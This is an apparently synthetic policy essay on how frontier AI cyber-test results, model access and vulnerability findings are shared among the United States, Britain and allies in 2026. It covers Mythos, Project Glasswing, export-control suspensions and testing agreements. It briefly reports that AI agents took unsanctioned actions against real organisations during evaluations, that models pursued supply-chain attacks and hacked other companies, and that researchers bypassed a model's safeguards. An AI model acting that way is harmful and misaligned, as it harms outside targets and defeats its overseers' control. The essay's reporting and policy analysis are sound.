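# Sharing frontier AI test results and cyber intelligence among the United States, Britain, Ukraine and other democracies

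## What there is to share, and who holds it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies build the models that are best at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and a few government bodies test them, often before the public can use them. What the companies and testers learn matters to other governments too, because the same operating systems, web browsers and network equipment run in nearly every country. On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale, which made it a pressing question how much of that knowledge should be shared between countries, with whom and on what terms.

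Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now outdo all but the best human specialists at this work, and that others would soon have the same abilities. By June, the company estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

A national cyber agency reading that forecast must decide which hospital or power-grid systems to patch first, and a list of the flaws already found would help it choose. It must also guess how soon ordinary criminals will have the same tools. Another government may already know much of this, and working it out again takes specialists, who are in short supply. The European office that polices frontier models, for example, began enforcement with 36 people, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is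 now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, reflects the worry of countries left outside. It argues that most decision-makers, apart from the few with access to the strongest models, lack the data, tools and contacts to prepare for the next crisis. As a precedent, it cites the self-spreading code that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a young researcher found a way to switch it off. Such code can spread to other countries even if one country already understands it.

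### The companies and agencies

Outsiders cannot test a frontier model until its developer allows it. Besides Anthropic, the main developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the Grok models.

In the United States, testing is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It recently changed its name, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but its agreements and assessments from mid-2026 use the old one. NIST also gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments",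 which may matter to European regulators who want its test results. Its independence is not secure either. In November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Two other American agencies want the models for their own work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian organisations, from banks to power plants, defend themselves. An ally that wants to know what the Americans have learned therefore has to deal with at least three bodies, which have not always had the same access to the models.

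Britain splits the work between two institutions. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government directorate, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and publishes much of what it finds. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the people who protect British networks. The Decoder reported that the two wrote jointly on how defenders can prepare for frontier AI.

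In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, supports member states and EU institutions with expertise. In Ukraine, the government's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, handles attacks on Ukrainian networks and publishes technical warnings about them. CERT-UA does not test frontier models, but it can offer first-hand knowledge of the attacks.

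### Six kinds of information

An agreement to share "AI test results" could cover any of six things: test scores, the methods and tasks used to produce them, access to the model itself, weaknesses in its safeguards, vulnerabilities it has found in other people's software, and intelligence on its misuse. These six have different owners, and leaking each would do different damage.

Scores are the easiest thing to share. When AISI retested Mythos Preview in May, a newer version completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in six out of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes that figure from AISI's public blog, so AISI evidently saw little danger in releasing it. Whoever runs the test, whether an outside tester or the developer, has the score first. A recipient can do little with a score alone beyond judging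 how worried to be. A finer breakdown would be more sensitive, because a hostile intelligence service could use a list of the tasks a model completes reliably to decide which model is worth stealing and what to use it for.

The tasks that produce the scores need more protection. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In longer simulations, it has to carry an attack through many steps. Whoever wrote a task holds it. That is usually the institute, although Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company building shared datasets, frameworks and workflows with NIST. If tasks and their solutions leak into training data, a later model can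 score well by having seen the answers, and the institute has to write new ones. The institute had only two simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", in use in May, so losing one would have set back its testing.

A government can share its general methods for designing and scoring a test without giving away the test itself. Even so, Washington has been guarded. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

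Access to the model is less a piece of information than a means of producing everything else on the list. A government with access can run its own tests and scan its own software, so it need not rely on anyone else's results. The developer holds this access and can grant it at very different levels. For national security testing, developers often give CAISI versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Most defenders get more restricted access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a finished output, such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask for an attack tool instead. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly.

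So a government that announces it has "access" to a model tells us little. The Next Web observed, for example, that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing, and that different versions can produce different results. The harm from a leak also depends on the form of access. A developer can cancel a stolen login, but nobody can recall copied weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and the thief can run the model without safeguards.

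Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, or that block its answers. The best-known weakness is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or staging a request so that the model complies anyway. TechSpot's *Five eyes articles* lists one among the events surrounding the June 2026 shutdown, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models worldwide. A government tester or an outsider may find a jailbreak first, and the developer learns of it when the finder chooses to tell. AISI looks for such weaknesses by arrangement, and its agreement with Microsoft includes research on how well safeguards work. Anyone who can reach the model can use a leaked jailbreak at once. A foreign government that receives one in confidence cannot fix the weakness, because only the developer can. It can better judge whether to trust a model that its own hospitals and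 ministries are about to buy, but a description of how serious the weakness is would serve that purpose nearly as well as the working method.

By contrast, a recipient can act on the details of a vulnerability. Anthropic's examples include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system often used in firewalls, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Whoever ran the scan learns of such a flaw first, and that may be the AI developer, a company checking its own code or a government agency. The software's maintainer, who has to write the fix, learns of it next. Until users install that fix, attackers can use a description of the flaw against them. Anthropic therefore published details only of flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document, which doesn't reveal the contents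 but lets anyone confirm later that the document existed and has not changed.

There has already been a dispute over who may pass such findings on. The first organisations to use Mythos Preview had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that they had pressed for this rule themselves because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers learned they were taking part. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others of an urgent risk. In May, Anthropic relaxed the terms. Participants may now share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry bodies, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they allow time for patching and leave out details that could be used in attacks. Meanwhile, American banks with access were sharing findings with community and regional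 banks that had none. Under the new terms, the company contract is no longer the main obstacle to a British or French participant warning its own government.

Governments have their own reasons to keep security flaws secret. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours", but no agency has publicly confirmed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. If the remark is even roughly accurate, the NSA has a list of flaws in US classified systems that it would be reluctant to show its closest ally. An agency that spies on foreign networks can also use unpatched flaws for spying instead of reporting them, and the exploits it keeps can be stolen. The code that reached the English hospitals in 2017 spread through a Windows exploit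 that, Microsoft's president said at the time, had been stolen from the NSA.

The last kind is intelligence on people who misuse AI models. Chinese operators used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Criminals have used AI models to write scripts and conduct ransom negotiations. The developer can see the accounts and requests used in such an operation, while the victim and the national response team see the malicious files and traffic. Each may lack what it needs to recognise the campaign until the evidence is combined, so this is the only kind on the list where a country with no frontier developer and no testing institute can give as much as it gets. A leak tips off the attackers, who open new accounts and change their tools, and it may expose victims who spoke in confidence.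 The information also goes out of date quickly, so a sharing arrangement that needs three weeks of clearances for each report is of little use.

### Testing by consent

Government testers know most of what they do because companies agreed to give them access. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's directives. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI may evaluate models before their release (pre-release access) and continue assessing them afterwards. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes, and testing can take place in classified settings. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still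 unreleased.

These arrangements are voluntary, according to NIST. It lists a clear understanding of AI capabilities "in government" among their purposes, but it clearly means the American government and mentions no foreign recipient. Microsoft announced an agreement with Britain's AISI alongside the one with CAISI, so AISI need not wait for CAISI to share what it learns about Microsoft's models. The two institutes have also had a memorandum on working together since 2024.

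Because access to a model depends on its developer's consent, Washington could not guarantee an ally access to Mythos in an international agreement. The model belongs to Anthropic, which could decline, delay or offer an older version. A government tester that relies on the company's goodwill for future access also has reason not to circulate unflattering results.

The partial exception is the European Union, where the AI Act gives regulators powers over the developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. In the spring, while Anthropic and the EU were still at odds over Mythos, a Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model, according to IAPP. The powers took effect on 2 August, and ENISA had Mythos in September. It is unclear whether the powers led to this access, because Anthropic had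 already agreed in principle in June, thirty members of the European Parliament had been pressing for access since May, and the Commission has not said what settled the matter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and ENISA had it within about a week, which suggests that regulators get access faster from a willing company than by relying on legal powers.

### Who received Mythos, and when

Anthropic provides Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named twelve launch partners, including itself. The other eleven were Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain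 critical software also received access, most of them unnamed. Anthropic usually puts the initial group at roughly 50. It offered the group up to $100 million in usage credits.

Government access was less orderly. Anthropic briefed CISA and the Commerce Department around the launch, but the briefings did not in themselves give them access. By 19 April the NSA was using the model, two sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026), even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was defending that view in court. CAISI was reportedly testing it too. CISA, whose purpose is defence, did not have it, Axios reported in another *Scoop*, and the Treasury was still negotiating. CISA had by then lost more than a third of its workforce, though it is unclear whether this slowed its request. It got full access only around 10 June and still had no clear guidance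 from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Sharing between two agencies of the same government took about two months, which suggests that sharing between governments could be at least as slow.

In Britain, Anthropic gave the model to AISI, which published its evaluation in April. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI, so a single grant of access served both the testers and the security services.

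On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish their names. According to Capital Brief, the Financial Times reported that the newcomers came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO. Ukraine's absence from this list is weak evidence that it was excluded, because the list came from one unnamed person and named only 15 countries, while Anthropic said there were more. Still, there is no public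 record of a Ukrainian body in the programme.

Most of the newcomers were companies and other infrastructure operators, so a country's presence on the list does not mean that its government could use the model. Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, did have access. According to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, it was the first government body outside the United States and Britain to get it.

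ENISA gained access to Mythos months after the press first reported that it was joining. On 1 June Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the agency was set to join, and within days other outlets were calling it a member, although it had only an offer. Months of negotiation over the scope of access followed, during which the June shutdown took place. Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic began restoring selected organisations' access late that month, with Washington's permission. However, Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at first returned only to approved American organisations. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the Commission confirmed that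 ENISA did not have. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cited an insider as saying that AISI had not received it either, despite having been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original.

In August Anthropic said it was still expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". On 6 October it folded the programme into a wider scheme with three levels of access, and said existing members would move to the Specialized Access level. All three levels include Mythos 5.1, so under the announced terms Glasswing members should get the version that ENISA lacked a month earlier.

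## American agencies first: the case and its record

Some of that waiting followed from a deliberate policy that American agencies should examine the strongest models before anyone abroad gets them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior administration official who told Politico in September 2026 that British testers had to wait "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". It also reports that the policy's purpose was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

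The official first argued that Washington owes nobody else a look at these models before release, because American companies built them and American law binds them. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that President Trump has also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Ownership explains why Washington can keep an ally waiting, but the position needs a security argument to show why it should.

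The best argument for putting American agencies first concerns secrecy. A test that shows a model breaking into a certain kind of network also shows that such networks are weak. If Senator Warner's account of Mythos and the classified systems is right, the government had urgent repairs to make, and officials had reason to tell nobody, including allies, until those repairs were done. But this argument holds only until the Americans have patched their systems, and by then allies that run the same software may not have started patching theirs.

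Extra recipients also mean extra places from which a model, or a finding about it, can escape. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department weighed "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a product ends up with someone other than the approved user, when it decided in June who could have Mythos 5. The record of Britain's AISI gives this argument some support. The institute disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on.

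American companies have had the same trouble at home. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then confirmed three such break-ins by its own models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said in October that the AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If Irving is right, a hostile state could steal the models directly from the companies without going through Britain. The risk of a leak is a stronger reason to set strict security conditions for everyone who holds a model than to single out foreigners.

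Another advantage for Washington, though one it has less reason to advertise, is bargaining power. A government that needs American consent to get early access to a model has a reason to accommodate Washington on other matters, such as how it regulates American companies. This is an inference, since officials justified the September request on security grounds. But the United States has used such dependence before, when it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025. Using this leverage also weakens it, because each refusal gives the ally another reason to look for a different supplier.

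### The order of 2 June

Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order that set procedures for putting American agencies first. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, refers to "an America First cybersecurity effort" and gives agencies 30 or 60 days for each task. Much of the order concerns repairing weak defenses, and all the beneficiaries it names are American. The Pentagon must give priority to defending its own networks. CISA must help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

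The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose together which trusted partners will get early access.

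Each step is optional for the company, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The period it requests is shorter than in an earlier draft, which set it at up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", not from public release, as some press accounts have it. An ally that became a trusted partner would therefore still get the model after the American agencies. The order does not mention allied governments or define a trusted partner, so it neither includes nor excludes AISI. It also does not forbid a company to give its model to British testers during the 30 days, under its own agreement with them. The September request would close that gap in the policy of American agencies first.

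Putting the NSA in charge also changes whom an ally has to persuade. AISI's memorandum is with CAISI, but the order does not mention CAISI and gives only a consulting role to its parent, NIST. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian standards body, that the criteria will not go through the usual public comment, and that developers may not know beforehand whether their models qualify. It also expected trouble for developers outside the United States, whose own governments might object to their submitting models to an American signals intelligence agency.

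The benchmark's tasks need protection, like those of any such test, but hiding the threshold is harder to defend to an ally. A foreign health ministry told that a model is "covered" learns only that it scored above an undisclosed threshold, which is little help in deciding how fast to patch its hospitals' computer systems.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until the beginning of August to work out a voluntary framework with developers. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Allied governments were among those waiting to read the final version. Under the order, the framework should set the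 terms on which agencies handle a model during the 30 days and cover the trusted partners. An ally would need to know both to plan around American testing.

People who took part have revealed a few details. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and expressly avoids restricting them after release, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* described the same division. The strongest Chinese models are open and so fall outside the framework, but allies do not depend on Washington to learn about them. In July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one, Kimi K3, and found that its hacking skills trailed those of the leading closed American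 models. The framework's secrecy therefore applies to closed models, which foreign testers find hardest to examine themselves.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to governing so important a technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories also complained, worried that a few dominant companies were shaping rules that could entrench closed models. An administration official responded to Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three largest, and that not being classified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

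A columnist at Semafor offered the more forgiving explanation that the government is hiding little because it has not yet worked out how to do the testing. That is plausible two months into a new kind of testing. If it is true, allies are missing less than they fear, but they are waiting on a process whose rules American officials are still making up.

Accounts differ on how voluntary the arrangement is. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. CNBC's sources said that the administration was now dictating who could join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme,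 Daybreak, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. An official replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Both accounts can be true, since a company can have the formal right to decide and still be unwilling to defy a government that has just shown how it can stop a release.

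### Nineteen days without Fable 5

That demonstration had come ten days after the executive order. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable's safeguards to find weaknesses in the weeks before the launch.

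At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, on pain of criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited export control law but gave no reason why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Axios reported that the ban covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. On its face, that included AISI, which had just helped to test the model. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

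The executive order's promise of no mandatory licensing offered no protection against the Commerce Department, which was using separate export powers. The clause only limits how officials may read the order's own section on frontier models.

Anthropic traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise on weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concludes that the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as an extra precaution, and none of the abilities special to Mythos. It adds that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

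This account comes from the company with the most to lose, and the letter contained no competing account. Still, several of the models Anthropic names were already on the market, so others could check its claim. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive research, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

The government had a report of a failed safeguard on a model that was three days old and available to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not yet know how far the failure went. Stopping a release to find out is a defensible precaution, and Anthropic itself accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is transparent and set out in statute. But it is odd that the directive left American citizens free to use the model, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass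 as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the directive would have cut off British hospitals and Japanese banks while leaving the weakness open to anyone in the United States.

Access came back in stages, with Americans first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. His letter waived the licence for named organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Everyone else stayed under the controls, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. The first group was a small set of American cybersecurity firms, according to the German broadcaster DW. The executive order had left "trusted partners" undefined, and in its first known use the term referred to an unpublished list of American organisations.

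Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI, without sending a letter, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners with government approval. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos, and the company agreed to the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model". The general release followed on 9 July.

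The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it went offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

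Anthropic went further in its published commitments, promising designated government partners expanded early access to its models and safeguards, as well as computing power for government tests. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and send them its reports on misuse before publication. Allies would want this information too, but Anthropic made the promises only to the US government, although it hoped that they might offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination".

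Not everyone regained access to Mythos 5 when the export controls ended. That day, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its remaining domestic and international partners. The company no longer needed a licence to send the model to Europe, so export controls alone do not explain why ENISA waited until September.

### The request about British testers

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available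 only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. There was no stated limit on how long the American tests might take. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico described a request, though some later reports call it an order or a ban, and neither company is known to have resisted it. Two days before the story broke, Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York.

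According to later accounts, including Butcher's, the White House's request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. If so, the White House made the request some time before it became public, because Jones was already reporting the missing test on 9 September. Kommersant dates the decision to late September, which would not explain the earlier omission. More likely, Anthropic was already following an American-first rule, perhaps dating from the June settlement, and Politico's report revealed a practice some weeks old.

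Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI certainly did not get to test before release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked these three to the request and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, and reported on 28 September that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI can test any model on sale as a customer could. Without early access, however, it cannot find weaknesses in time for the developer to fix them before launch, and it often cannot test versions with reduced safeguards.

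The official's claim that this had been the policy with every new frontier model is hard to reconcile with events in the spring and early summer. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within weeks of the announcement, and it was attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, in the same period as the US government. American agencies may have had each model a little earlier, but they were not then asking the British to wait until they had finished.

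On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position and would again let developers give AISI unreleased models. According to Butcher's summary, this covered Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Reuters interpreted the move as a softening towards international safety work, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had announced two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. The reports do not specify whether AISI may now test alongside American agencies or must still test after them.

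The first large test of the reversal came on 9 November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By 25 November, AISI's blog listed no evaluation of either model or of Mythos 5.1. This is weak evidence that AISI did not test them, because it does not publish all its work and some results take months to write up, although it published its evaluation of Mythos Preview more quickly. It is therefore unclear whether Britain regained early access to Anthropic's strongest models.

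### Relying on American permission

Washington relented each time. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, and the White House reportedly dropped its request about AISI less than three weeks after the press disclosed it. An ally could reasonably conclude that American restrictions are temporary precautions, and that a short wait is acceptable for models somebody else paid to build.

Whether the wait is short depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model. AISI estimated in the summer that the best open models match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. By that estimate, a 30-day American head start uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the time an ally has to prepare. ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 used up roughly two fifths to three quarters of it. Allies can plan for a head start only if it ends on a fixed date, and such a head start does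 them far less harm than one that lasts until officials in Washington act to end it.

The dates have not been fixed so far. The June directive arrived late on a Friday and took effect at once. The September request went to the companies, and the British public learned of it from a newspaper. The executive order contains no commitments to allies, and under its closing provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A defender abroad who relied on a Mythos model every day to find and fix flaws would have had to stop that work on 12 June, without warning and without knowing when it could resume.

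Ropes & Gray expected voluntary rules that most companies follow to become a standard. That could help allies if the standard were public and included how long they must wait. If Britain regained its access, it did so because a minister could lobby the White House on behalf of an institute that Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Few other governments have anything comparable to bargain with.

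## A small circle: the United States, Britain and the Five Eyes

Britain's bargaining strength comes partly from its long practice in trading secrets with Washington. The two countries have pooled intercepted communications since the Second World War, and with Canada, Australia and New Zealand they form the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance. Advocates of a small circle would begin with governments that already share intelligence. Their officials hold security clearances, use networks built for secrets, and are used to originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass on a secret without the supplier's consent. A new coalition would have to set all this up before its members could share anything sensitive.

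A secret shared within a small group can also leak from fewer places. Suppose, for illustration, that each member had a 2% chance of leaking a shared secret in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n members would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 4% for two members, 10% for five and 45% for thirty. But some governments are more careful than others, and some hold far more secrets. According to Microsoft, the Windows exploit used in the 2017 hospital attacks was stolen from the NSA, and even the smallest group would include the United States. Adding a careful sixth member may matter less than how well the United States guards its own files.

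The case is strongest for unpatched vulnerabilities and private test tasks, and weak for headline scores, which AISI publishes anyway.

### The 2024 memorandum and the first joint tests

The American and British testing institutes have had an agreement with each other since April 2024, when both were called the AI Safety Institute. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a memorandum of understanding that took effect immediately. The institutes would align their scientific methods and share technical research and information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. They planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. Both governments also committed to seeking similar partnerships with other countries.

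The one-sentence summary in UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* includes a promise to "share model access" that the American announcement leaves out. Neither institute could keep that promise without the developers' consent. The headline of a 2024 news report, *US, UK ink AI pact modeled on intel sharing agreements*, compared the deal to arrangements between spy agencies, but the American announcement describes two civilian institutes working together and mentions no channel for classified material.

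Britain shared test results with the United States within months. Anthropic's documentation for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, says that AISI tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with the American institute. The post suggests that AISI probably had only shallow access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. If so, the shared results may have understated what the model could do.

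Both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They published their findings four weeks later in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the "joint" testing consisted of "separate but complementary tests" of the model's biological, cyber and software skills and of its safety, and the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release. They published only the American results on biology.

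The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes "significant shortcomings" in the results on biology and safeguards, and highlights how well the model did at biological research when the testers gave it specialist software. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explains how the American team built an AI "judge" to grade its safeguard tests and reproduces the judge's instructions, so any other government could copy the approach without belonging to the circle.

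The institutes ran a second joint test in December 2024, on OpenAI's o1, again before release. They had by then tested two unreleased models from two companies, while the memorandum had planned only one exercise, on a model already open to the public.

### What the institutes have done since

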